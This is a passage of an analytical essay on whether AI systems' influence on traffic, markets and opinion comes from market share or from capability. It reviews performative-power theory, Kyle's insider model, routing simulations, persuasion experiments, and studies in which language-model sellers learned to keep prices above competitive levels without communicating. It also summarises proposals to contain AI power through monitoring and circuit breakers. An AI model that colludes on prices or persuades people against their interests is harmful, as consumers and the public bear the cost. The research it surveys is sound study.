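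Suppose a firm forecasts travel times, measures its error in minutes, and affects only those times, so that L is 1. If its performative power is 3 seconds, steering can reduce its average error by at most 12 seconds, so the firm can treat traffic as given, as a price-taker treats prices. If its power is 5 minutes, the limit is 20 minutes, which rules out very little.

The theorem supports the deployment claim in one important respect, because it shows that a small firm gains almost nothing by planning around its own effects, however skilled its forecasters are. But it limits only the firm's gain, not its effect on people. A firm with great power may affect people greatly without benefiting from it. The theorem also covers only goals that average over individuals. An agent whose reward depends on who wins a close election could gain a great deal by changing a few votes, even though its average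 effect on voters is tiny.

### Advantage over the alternatives

A large share does not guarantee power over people who have somewhere else to go. Hardt and colleagues study this with a model in which participants alter themselves to satisfy an algorithm, as creators do when they change their videos to win promotion. Promotion is worth γ to a creator, and the best alternative elsewhere is worth β. The creator will spend at most the difference,

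Δγ = max(0, γ − β).

If promotion brings in 100 and another site would bring in 70, the creator spends up to 30 on changes. For the platform's power, this implies

P ≤ 2LΔγ,

where L now converts money spent into the size of the change. The 2 appears because a creator may already have spent up to 30 to please the current algorithm, and may spend up to 30 on a change in the opposite direction after the next update.

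The bound applies even to a monopoly. A platform that carries every video in the country has no power over creators in this model if they would do just as well without it. Being better than the alternatives is a form of relative capability, and it works here much as lower cost did for Bertrand's firm, whose room of 30 equaled its advantage over its rival. Relative capability is therefore essential even in a theory of market position. If every platform improved equally, though, Δγ would stay the same, and so would the limit on each platform's power.

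Δγ reflects market share as well as skill. Creators value a platform largely for its audience, so a site with a mediocre algorithm and a billion viewers can be worth far more to them than one with a better algorithm and a thousand viewers. Contracts that tie creators to one site also keep β low. In such cases the advantage comes from market share, and a rival with better technology may be unable to reduce it.

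#### What foresight changes

The same model helps to separate an agent's ability to foresee its effects from the size of those effects. Suppose a platform gives each video a score, a creator can raise the score at a cost of 1 per point, and Δγ is 10. In past data, videos that scored above 60 were more likely than not to succeed. A platform that learns only from these data promotes everything above 60. Creators whose videos would have scored between 50 and 60 then raise their scores to 60 without making the videos any better, and the platform promotes too many weak videos.

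A platform that foresees this sets the bar at 70, and only creators who would have scored at least 60 anyway find it worthwhile to reach it. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best bar in this setting is higher than the naive one by exactly Δγ. The platform's choices are then as accurate as if nobody had adapted. But creators may have adapted just as much as before. If as many videos start between 60 and 70 as between 50 and 60, creators add the same total number of points under both bars. The makers of stronger videos now add those points instead of the makers of weaker ones, and a creator who starts at 60 gives up the full 10 to gain a promotion worth 10.

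#### Personal rules

A platform's influence can also grow while its market share and the value of its service stay fixed. Suppose three videos score 30, 50 and 65, and each creator would raise their score by up to 10 points to win promotion. A single promotion threshold can raise only one video's score. A threshold of 60, for example, lifts the second video by 10 points, for an average change of 3.3. If the platform can set a separate threshold for each creator, at 40, 60 and 75, all three videos rise by 10 points.

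Hardt and colleagues prove that full personalization gives a firm as much power as people's willingness to adapt allows. Formally, personalization gives the firm more actions, which fits the deployment claim. But in practice, the firm would have to know how much each person is willing to adapt, which takes data and skill at prediction. Personalization is therefore one of the more plausible ways for a capable system to gain influence without gaining users.

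#### Two identical services

Competition can reduce a firm's performative power to zero. In another version of the model, two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, and each participant goes to whichever firm offers the better deal. Hardt and colleagues prove that neither firm has any performative power when both set the same bar and neither gains by changing it. If one firm raises its bar, its customers switch to the other without changing their behavior. If it lowers its bar, it accepts so many unsuitable people that it loses money, and the theorem excludes moves that lose money.

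Each firm may serve half the population and still have zero power, so the theorem implies that power cannot be equated with market share any more than with skill. The theorem applies only if users can switch at no cost and the two services are equally good, and it does not cover a firm with enough outside funding to afford a period of losses. Participants still adapt to the bar that both firms use, but neither firm can change how much they adapt by acting alone.

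### Many small firms

A group of firms can change a whole population even when each firm has almost no power alone. Hardt and colleagues analyse an economy of C firms with the same goal, in which each person picks one firm at random. When a single firm changes its model, it affects 1/C of the people. If a monopolist's update would move people by 15 units on average, the same update by one of a hundred firms moves the average by 0.15.

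As the number of firms grows, each firm's power shrinks towards zero, and its best strategy is to fit the data it sees. But the data still differ from what they would have been without any algorithm. Hardt and colleagues show that when all the firms settle on the same model, the economy approaches a *performatively stable point*, a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces. If a hundred navigation companies all learn from the same traffic records and send their drivers down the same road, the road fills up, although none of them could have filled it alone.

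If the firms agreed to act together, they would have the power of a monopolist and could choose the point with the lowest error after everyone has reacted. That point may be very far from the one they reach separately. Similarly, a thousand wheat farms together determine the price of wheat, but they can choose that price only if they form a cartel.

The share that matters for the deployment claim may be larger than any one company's. An agent that handles 1 percent of trips has little effect by itself, but a developer who looks only at that 1 percent will miss the combined effect when 99 similar agents arrive in the same month. The argument holds only if the companies' agents behave alike. If a hundred companies' agents favoured different roads, traffic could stay much as it was or spread more evenly. Capability may matter indirectly, because if there is one best answer on the available data,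 more capable agents from different companies are more likely to find it and so to act alike.

### A trader who knows more than the market

The same hedge fund can be a price-taker in one market and a price-setter in another. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) contrast Apple shares, which trade so often that even a big fund barely affects their price, with small, rarely traded stocks, whose price a single trader can move. The fund is equally skilled in both markets. But the slides also note that if other traders know a seller is better informed than they are, they can learn from the sale, and what they infer may move the price. Cournot's model does not include this effect.

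*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models this with three kinds of participants. One insider knows the true value v of a share. Noise traders buy and sell at random, regardless of v. Market makers set the price and fill all the orders, but they see only the total, so they cannot tell the insider's orders from the rest. Competition forces them to set the price equal to their best estimate of v.

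Before trading, the market makers expect a value of p₀, with a standard deviation of σ_v. The noise traders' total order has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_u, and both quantities follow the normal distribution. Suppose the price rises by λ for every share in the total order. If the insider buys x shares, the price will be p₀ + λx on average, and the insider's expected profit is

(v − p₀ − λx) · x.

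This is largest when v − p₀ − 2λx = 0, so the insider buys

x = (v − p₀)/(2λ).

The average price is then p₀ + λx = p₀ + (v − p₀)/2. In a single round of trading, the insider's private knowledge moves the price, on average, halfway to the true value.

The market makers' side fixes λ. The insider's order is β(v − p₀), with β = 1/(2λ), and the best estimate of v from the total order has the slope βσ_v²/(β²σ_v² + σ_u²). Setting this slope equal to λ gives

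λ = σ_v/(2σ_u).

Suppose the expected value is $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Each share ordered then raises the price by half a cent. An insider who knows that the true value is $110 buys 1,000 shares at an average price of $105 and makes $5,000. Buying 2,000 would push the price to $110 and eliminate the profit. A trader with the same information who took the price of $100 as given would expect to gain $10 on every share and keep buying well beyond 1,000.

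An insider who knows the share's value moves the price more, but has a reason to hold back if they also know that their own trades move it. So in this model, an agent that foresees its effects does have smaller ones, because those effects are bad for it. However, the insider limits the effect partly by delaying it. When Kyle extends the model to many rounds of trading, the insider spreads the purchases out, and in the limit of continuous trading, the price by the close reflects everything the insider knows.

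Kyle's model provides some of the best support in economics for the capability claim. If nobody had private knowledge, λ would be zero, and market makers would have no reason to change the price in response to orders. Once an insider is present, every order moves the price, including orders from traders without private knowledge. This is an endogenous shift in the strict sense, because the same purchase now has a different consequence for everyone. The more valuable the insider's knowledge is likely to be, the larger λ becomes.

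The insider also moves the average price just as much in a bigger market. If noise trading doubles, λ halves, the insider buys 2,000 shares instead of 1,000, and the average price is still $105. The insider's profit doubles because the additional random orders make the larger purchase just as hard to detect. University at Buffalo's *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, a set of lecture notes, concludes that inside information is worth more in a widely held and frequently traded share.

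But Kyle's insider is never a small participant, because the model doesn't limit how much the insider can buy. The insider's orders grow in proportion to the market and always account for half of the variance in the total order. If a broker limited the insider to 10 shares, the order would move the price by 5 cents, at half a cent per share. If the market makers knew of the limit, they would treat nearly all of the total order as noise, and the same 10 shares would move the price by less than a tenth of a cent. The insider would know just as much as before but would be in the same position as the small workshop.

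### Capability and power in the debate about AI

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction for AI as a whole. They divide intelligence into capability and power, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". In their view, power is what matters for AI's impact. As they describe it, the usual worry about advanced AI is that growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control.

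Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop it from turning into power. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor propose, among other things, giving a system access only to the resources its task requires, monitoring it as it runs, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. These measures restrict an agent's action space and its integration without reducing its capability.

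Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument for separating capability from power comes from human history. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. This is convincing evidence that brains alone do not confer power, but weaker evidence that capability doesn't, because they themselves describe technology as increasing human capabilities. An engine lets a person do more, and an AI agent that can write software may be able to make some of its own tools.

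Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on an AI system's power are external, so the system could not remove them by improving its own design. They also describe certain levels of capability as necessary but not always sufficient for a transformative impact. This position is more moderate than the view that capability is irrelevant, and it fits Cournot's example well, since the firm needed both the lower cost and the room to expand before the price fell to 50.

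A drug discovery example in the November 2026 essay by Kapoor and colleagues shows both the strength and the limits of this position. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients would not benefit at the same pace because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues treat this delay as the starting point for analysis and ask whether computer simulations and reformed regulators could make testing faster. If simulations became good enough to replace part of a trial, capability would have helped remove an obstacle that looked external, although regulators would still have to accept the results.

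*the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes power to authority and to the trust that leads many people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, however well or badly the president reasons. Morgenstern's forecaster needed authority for much the same reason. The example of the president shows that power does not require exceptional intelligence, but it leaves open whether exceptional intelligence could win authority and trust.

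Much therefore depends on how persuasive AI agents can be. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticised existing tests because the people being persuaded often had nothing to lose, or only a small bonus. If the prediction is right, the owner of a bridge can keep a capable agent off it by refusing permission. Otherwise, an agent with one user and no special access could persuade people to give it more users and more access, and limits on its market share and actions would hold only as long as the people in charge of them could resist its arguments.

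## Simulations that vary share and skill separately

In a simulation, researchers can change an agent's skill while keeping its share of the market fixed, or change its share while keeping its skill fixed. The route-choice model of Toso and colleagues allows both in a single formula. Two roads lead from the same origin to the same destination. A fraction α of drivers use a navigation app. The others choose by habit, with a fraction r₁ of them taking road 1 and r₂ taking road 2. The fraction of all drivers who take road 1 is

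R₁ = (1 − α) · r₁ + α / (1 + (r₂/r₁) · exp((τ₁ − τ₂)/η)).

The first term counts the drivers without the app. The second counts the app's users, who respond to the current travel times τ₁ and τ₂. If the two times are equal, the exponential is 1 and the users split between the roads as everyone else does. If road 1 is faster, the exponential shrinks and more users take it. The larger the noise parameter η, the larger the time difference needed to change their choice. When η is close to zero, every user takes the faster road, and when η is very large, users drive as if they had no app.

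Toso and colleagues note that η can stand for the accuracy of the app's information, which is part of capability, but they mostly read 1/η as the drivers' compliance, which is part of integration. The formula cannot distinguish the two, because drivers can spread over the roads in the same way whether they often ignore a perfect forecast or always follow a poor one.

Suppose that half of all drivers take each road by habit, that road 1 is 5 minutes faster, and that both travel times stay at their starting values. With η at 5 minutes, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so 1/1.37 = 73.1 percent of the app's users take road 1 instead of 50 percent. If 5 percent of drivers have the app, it shifts 5 percent of 23.1 points, or 1.2 percentage points, of all traffic to road 1.

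| Noise (η) | App users on the faster road | Traffic moved at 5% share | Traffic moved at 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 56.2% | 0.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 minutes | 73.1% | 1.2 points | 11.6 points |
| 1 minute | 99.3% | 2.5 points | 24.7 points |
| none | 100% | 2.5 points | 25 points |

An app with no information would move nobody, so an app needs some accuracy to have any effect on traffic. While the noise is large, the traffic moved is roughly α · r₁ · r₂ · (τ₂ − τ₁)/η, so doubling the app's share has the same effect as doubling its accuracy. But more accuracy adds little once nearly all users are on the faster road, and a perfect app with 5 percent of drivers moves less traffic than a very poor one with 50 percent.

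### When the roads fill up

Real travel times change as drivers switch roads, so Toso and colleagues also calculate where the traffic settles. Their example has a short one-lane road that can carry 900 cars an hour and a longer two-lane road that can carry 1,800. A third of drivers habitually take the short road. With the paper's parameters and 1,500 cars arriving an hour, an accurate app cuts the average trip from 7.0 minutes when nobody has it to 6.3 minutes when 27.5 percent of drivers do. At about 30 percent, both roads take equally long, and further users make no difference because they split between the two roads.

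When 2,100 cars an hour arrive, traffic can get stuck at the origin. Out of habit, 693 of them take the short road, which leaves room for 207 more. The other 1,407 would normally take the long road, so the short road is full once the app has diverted about 15 percent of them. The short road then takes about 7 minutes and the long one nearly 10, so the app keeps recommending the short road. The model's travel times don't include the wait to get onto the short road, so cars pile up at its entrance even though the two roads together have room for everyone.

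The share of drivers needed for this to happen depends heavily on the app's accuracy. With noise of 6 minutes, the queue forms only if nearly every driver has the app. With noise of 36 seconds, it forms when about 15 percent do. Reducing the noise to 7 seconds barely changes that threshold, and even perfect information cannot bring it below 14.7 percent. In this model, then, skill can greatly reduce the share an app needs to cause a jam, but an app with too small a share cannot cause one, however skilled it is.

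The app could prevent the jam with a different kind of skill, counting the wait at the entrance. Its users would then start taking the long road as soon as the wait cancelled out the short road's advantage. A more capable app can therefore have a larger or smaller effect on traffic, depending on whether it gets better at measuring the wrong quantity or starts counting the wait.

Toso and colleagues checked their results in Aimsun, a traffic simulator that moves each car individually. They raised the share of drivers using the app from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten and simulated 15 minutes of traffic each time. As the theory predicts, the short road filled up, fewer cars got through, and the access road became more crowded. The crowding levelled off instead of growing without limit. Total travel time on the two roads fell at high shares, but only because fewer cars had reached them.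 Both the theoretical model and the simulation have one origin, one destination and two roads, and the drivers without the app never change their route however long they wait.

In an earlier simulation, *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues, 2017) modelled the I-210 freeway through Pasadena, near Los Angeles, and two ordinary roads parallel to it. When no one uses a navigation app, most drivers stay on the freeway, even though it is slower than the other two roads. As app use grows, more drivers leave the freeway, and at about 17 percent all three routes take equally long, so no driver can save time by switching.

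The effect of share also levels off here, well before most drivers have the app. An app with live data stops sending cars to a road that has become slow, which the services in the Italian simulations of Cornacchia and colleagues could not do. At high shares, better information may therefore limit how much an app changes traffic.

Live data can also destabilize traffic. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) assume that every driver follows an app that updates the route at each junction. The fraction of drivers choosing a road grows as long as that road is faster than the average of the alternatives. Because roads take time to fill, too many drivers are already heading for one of two parallel highways by the time both are equally slow. That highway then becomes the slower one, and drivers shift back to the other. Bianchin and Pasqualetti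 show that congestion can oscillate between the two highways indefinitely, even though a steady state exists that would carry all the traffic.

Unlike in Krall's model, the drivers' information is up to date, but it describes the roads as they are now, not as drivers will find them in ten minutes. An app that could forecast those conditions might damp the swings. Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose the simpler remedy of slowing the rate at which drivers react, for example by updating recommendations less often. That reduces integration without changing the app's skill or share. Everyone in their model uses the app, so we can't learn from the model how many users it takes to start the oscillation.

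### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Drivers affect each other by taking up space, but sellers also watch and respond to each other's moves. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let simulated sellers set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and updates its estimate of each one's value. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that these programs came to charge more than the competitive price without being told to. When a rival cut its price, they lowered theirs too, then gradually returned to the high price. But they needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them.

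Fish and colleagues replaced the learning programs with language models, which need no such training. Two sellers, each run by GPT-4, set prices for 300 rounds. Each received both prices and its own sales and profit, could not communicate with the other, and was instructed to maximize its long-run profit. A unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price alone, was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both sellers would have charged 1.92. In 21 runs with a prompt that mentioned the benefits of undercutting, the sellers averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, 15 percent above the competitive price. With a prompt that stressed only profit, they charged even more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profit came close to the maximum.

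The competitive price already includes the markup that each seller's position allows, as in Cournot's formula, so the additional 15 percent comes from how the sellers expect each other to respond. To test this, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a seller's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller then set substantially higher prices, even though it was the same model with the same half of the market.

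These experiments compare stronger and weaker models twice, but never in the same market. Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models, each as the only seller in its market. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs. The other four, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, never did, and the researchers left them out of the main experiment. Two years later, they repeated the two-seller experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, 22 percent above the competitive level, and profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. GPT-4 had come close to monopoly profits with the same prompt. Finding a profitable price evidently takes some skill, but the much stronger GPT-5.2 did not earn higher profits than GPT-4 had. The researchers had also changed how the sellers stored their notes, so the difference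 may not be entirely due to the model.

### Equal shares with unequal effects

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, varied which AI models competed in a simulated market. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, each run by a low-cost model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. When all four sellers used DeepSeek, the average price was 1.51. Replacing two or all four of them with another model shows how prices change as that model's share grows.

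| Model replacing DeepSeek | None of four sellers | Two of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.51 | 1.82 | 2.29 |
| Claude | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.91 |
| GPT | 1.51 | 1.55 | 2.62 |

Prices rise with share in every row, as the deployment claim predicts. But with two of the four sellers, Gemini raises the average price by 0.31, while Claude and GPT raise it by 0.05 or less. All three have the same share, permitted actions and connection to the market. If greater skill explained this gap, that would be evidence against the deployment claim.

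Lee attributes this to habit. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both models adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped reacting, so the market stayed near the level it had reached, which was higher with Gemini because its sellers had started higher. Lee used each company's cheapest tier, with reasoning turned off or as low as possible, to keep the models close in scale. They may still have differed in skill, since their list prices ranged from 5 cents to a dollar per million input tokens. Results also varied widely between runs, and most of the effects of mixing models are too uncertain to rely on individually.

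The GPT sellers affected the market most when they were the only sellers, and it is hard to attribute this to skill. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying near the other sellers' prices. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. On average, the sellers earned less than they would have at the competitive price. Two GPT sellers were also usually enough to keep a market from reaching a stable price. Only 11 of 100 runs that included GPT reached one, compared with 102 of 120 runs without it.

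The Gemini sellers raised the market price, but the DeepSeek sellers profited more from it. In markets with two sellers of each kind, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek took more of the customers, and Gemini rarely cut its price in response. If skill at this task means earning profit, DeepSeek was the more skilled seller in these markets.

### Traders that think alike

The fullest attempt to vary both share and model strength comes from finance. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainders across models. The remainders were more alike among more capable models, but coming from the same company made no clear difference.

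Such likeness matters because independent quirks cancel out in a crowd and shared ones do not. If each of N traders has quirks with variance σ² and the average correlation between two traders is ρ, the variance of the crowd's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term approaches zero as the number of traders grows, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues measured σ² as 0.021 and the second term as 0.010. A hundred independent traders would reduce the variance to 0.0002, but a hundred of these correlated traders would reduce it only to 0.0101.

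This is some of the best evidence that different companies' agents act more alike as they improve, which could increase their combined effect on their environment without any of them gaining users. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be.

In the second part of the study, Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. They replaced between zero and 100 percent of the traders who bought and sold at random with copies of a language model. The larger the model's share, the more closely the price followed the true value. When all the random traders were replaced, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This ranking is explained by the size of the orders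 each model placed for a given gap between price and true value, not by its ability to spot the gap. Sonnet, the strongest of the three, placed the smallest orders and so corrected the price least.

Every trader then received the same false commentary, according to which the stated true value was 25 to 30 percent too high in each round. A larger share now increased the error, which reached five to seven times the baseline at full share. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54 percent for Haiku and 68 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With harmless commentary, all three models' orders had always done so. Share therefore determined the size of the effect, while the information the traders had in common determined whether it was good or bad.

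In the first part of the study, different companies' models were more alike at higher levels of capability. The market simulations in the second part could not test whether this similarity affects prices, because each market contained copies of only one language model, whose decisions would be similar at any level of capability.

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) studied 15 language models and put stronger and weaker ones in the same market. In these mixed markets, the advanced models adapted their forecasts to what the others were doing, which let them profit at the expense of less sophisticated traders but could also make prices more volatile. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the traders tended to produce them. An advanced trader that expects others to bid up a price can gain by joining in, so its foresight may amplify the crowd's behaviour.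 Kyle's insider, by contrast, foresees the effect of a large order and holds back.

### Agents competing for limited capacity

Shared information can cause losses even when it is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents learned from a shared record that a service had recovered, and many of them then chose it at the same time and competed for its capacity. Giving each agent a different number, with no stated purpose, reduced the problem, and groups running two of the models then completed between 7.21 and 7.50 of eight jobs. Giving every agent the same number did not have this benefit, because the agents needed some way to differ.

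In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. In the simplest population, each agent tossed a weighted coin. In the most elaborate, the agents ran different small language models, learned from experience and formed groups. With room for only one agent, the elaborate population overloaded the resource 91.5 percent of the time, whereas the coin-tossers would do so about 26 percent of the time. With room for most of the agents, the elaborate population rarely overloaded the resource and did better than the coin-tossers.

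Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents decides whether sophistication helps. However, the comparison favours the simple agents because Johnson weighted their coin to match the capacity, so that with room for two of seven agents, each tried with a probability of two in seven. The added features also made the agents more varied and responsive, but not necessarily more skilled. Johnson also reports a companion test that is more relevant to capability. GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game, and the larger models did worse. As in the main experiment, the agents made up the whole population, so the test does not show what one strong agent would do among many weak ones.

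### Responses that the modeller chose in advance

Part of each result follows from a rule that the researchers wrote. In the market of Ross and colleagues, the price changes by δ times the net order, divided by the number of traders, where δ is a constant. An order for ten shares has the same immediate effect whether the strongest or the weakest model places it. Kyle's market makers would react more strongly to orders if they suspected that a trader was well informed, but this rule includes no such adjustment. Skill can affect the price only through the size, direction and timing of orders, and one trader's influence shrinks as the market grows because the formula divides by the number of traders.

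Pricing experiments similarly fix how customers behave. Fish et al. and Lee both use a formula that turns prices into sales and stays the same for the whole run. Customers never organise a boycott or learn to distrust a seller, no new firm enters to undercut the others, and no regulator intervenes. A real market might respond to a skilful seller in any of these ways. The agents' options are just as narrow. A seller can only set a price and a navigation app can only recommend a road, so an agent that was good at finding actions nobody had thought of could not use that skill.

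To test the claim by Trivedi and colleagues that people and institutions adapt more sharply to more capable systems, a simulation would need people who are free to respond in ways its designers did not list. Language models could play those people, but they may play them badly. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language-model traders usually kept prices near the true value, whereas human traders tend to produce booms and crashes, and it warns against using the models in place of human subjects. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), however, markets of language models produced a bubble on average, with prices climbing above the true value of 14 before falling back. A simulated public could therefore look steady or excitable depending on which models the researchers chose and how they set up the market.

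## Measurements on deployed systems

Real people respond as they like, unlike simulated customers, so their behaviour is better evidence. It is also harder to interpret, because nobody can observe the same month both with and without a system. Researchers address this by randomly assigning people to different versions of a system, or by comparing a place the system reached with a similar place it did not.

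### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Alphabet, Google's parent company, 2.42 billion euros for favouring Google's own price-comparison service. An update to the search algorithm had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and had put Google's service in an eye-catching box. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine in 2024. The number of visitors such an update diverts reflects Google's performative power. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured that power from outside the company in *An engine not a camera*.

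A Chrome extension written for the study rearranges the search results page in the roughly 40 milliseconds before the user sees it. For each search, the extension picks one of seven versions at random. One is the original, and three others each swap two of the top three results. The fifth removes shopping boxes, the sixth removes both shopping boxes and the advertisements at the top, and the seventh removes both and also swaps the first two results. The version stays the same if someone reloads the page or repeats a search, so the results don't jump around.

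Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used the extension in their everyday browsing and produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99 percent of them on Google. The first result got 43 percent of the clicks on the original page and 24 percent when the extension moved it to second place, a drop of 44 percent. Moving it to third place reduced its clicks by more than half. On average, whichever result was on top got the most clicks, but Google's original first result got more clicks there than the other two results did, so relevance also mattered.

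The largest effect, 66 percent, comes from comparing a result at the top of a page without advertisements or boxes with the same result in second place on a page that has both. Not counting the advertisements, the boxes and the swap together had an effect of 53 percent. These figures are less precise than the 44 percent because only 3.2 percent of the searches brought up a shopping box, which left fewer than 2,000 events divided among seven versions of the page. But they come from the kind of search that the Commission's case was about.

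The participants were volunteers the researchers had approached personally, and they may not search as other people do. The experiment also included only small changes. A separate experiment on Bing, which was part of the Commission's case, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. Each search got its own random version, so nobody used a worse Google for months at a time. The experiment therefore could not measure whether a permanent change would drive some users away or lead websites to redesign their pages.

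About 600 of the searches went through Bing, Microsoft's much less popular search engine. Swapping the first two results seemed to have an even larger effect there, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few searches. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that Bing puts more advertisements and special items between the ordinary results, which pushes the second one further down the page. If the finding holds up, a small search engine influences each user's clicks about as strongly as a large one does, and their total influence differs because of the number of users.

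#### From clicks to a website's traffic

A website loses little from a bad position on Google if few of its visitors come from there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express this as

P(all visits) ≥ α · P(visits through the search engine),

where P is performative power and α is the fraction of the site's visits that come through the search engine. They then go through a calculation, first sketched in the paper on the experiment, for an imaginary price-comparison site. Suppose that 80 percent of its visitors arrive from Google. (The Commission's decision put the figure for such sites as high as 82 percent.) Suppose also that 70 percent of those visitors click while the site is among the top two results. At the top, rearranging the page can divert 66 percent of clicks. In second place the effect is assumed to be a fifth smaller, and the calculation cautiously applies this lower figure to both places:

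0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30.

Google could therefore redirect about 30 percent of the site's traffic. Only the 66 percent comes from the experiment, and the 70 percent is an assumption. The reduction of a fifth looks cautious, because in the plain swaps, moving down one place lost the second result 39 percent of its clicks, compared with 44 percent for the first. If Google only swapped results and left the advertisements and boxes alone, the 66 percent would become 44 percent, and Google could redirect about 20 percent of the site's traffic.

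If the search engine supplied 5 percent of the visitors instead of 80, the same rearrangement would redirect less than 2 percent of the traffic. The effect would be about as small if Google kept its 80 percent but could divert only 4 percent of clicks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that great performative power requires both substantial control over local traffic and a large market share.

This is a measured example of the deployment claim, but local control is not the same as capability. Google has this control because it sits between searchers and the web and is free to arrange the page as it likes. Those are matters of integration and action space. Skill probably contributes too, since people may click on the top result because earlier top results served them well. The experiment did not vary Google's skill at ranking, so it cannot show how much of the 44 percent a search engine that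 ranked less well would keep.

### Stronger and weaker persuaders

Persuasion experiments come closer to a proper test of the capability claim. Each participant talks to one model about one issue, so the models differ in skill but have the same reach, permitted actions and kind of contact with people. A model's performance at persuasion is also its effect on the person in the conversation, whereas in other tasks performance and effect on the surroundings are rarely the same thing.

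The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The average effect, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation, was 9.4 points.

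Each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, added 1.59 points. The largest model had about 60,000 times the compute of the smallest, so this trend implies a gap of less than 8 points between them. Among the models that companies had finished with their own training methods, each tenfold increase added only 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85.

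*Post-training*, the further training that turns a general predictor of text into a usable assistant, mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size, differed by 3.50 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies written at each turn by a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

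Compute and post-training both count as sources of capability here because both change how well the model does the task, so capability does affect the outcome of a conversation. But the best GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points, only about twice as far as the small model did without its helper.

Tailoring these conversations with information about each participant's views and background added 0.43 points on average, and never as much as a full point. This is less than one might expect, since Hardt and colleagues proved that, in theory, separate rules for each person can greatly increase a firm's power. But the models could already respond to what each person wrote, so the experiment measures only the benefit of knowing more in advance.

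Newer models differ too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with seven models from 2025 and 19,145 participants. In the second, on the American minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants, the models argued against each participant's existing view.

| Model | Additional people persuaded, per hundred |
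|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 |

Claude came first and Grok last on both issues, but these averages have standard errors of 3 to 5 people per hundred, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Changing the instructions could matter more than changing the model. GPT-5 persuaded 20.4 people per hundred when told only to persuade, and 11.0 when told to rely on facts and evidence. The same instruction helped Claude and Grok, so a single way of prompting does not rank the models' abilities fairly.

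*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. With only three to five results for each family, it could easily have missed a real difference.

#### What the better persuaders do

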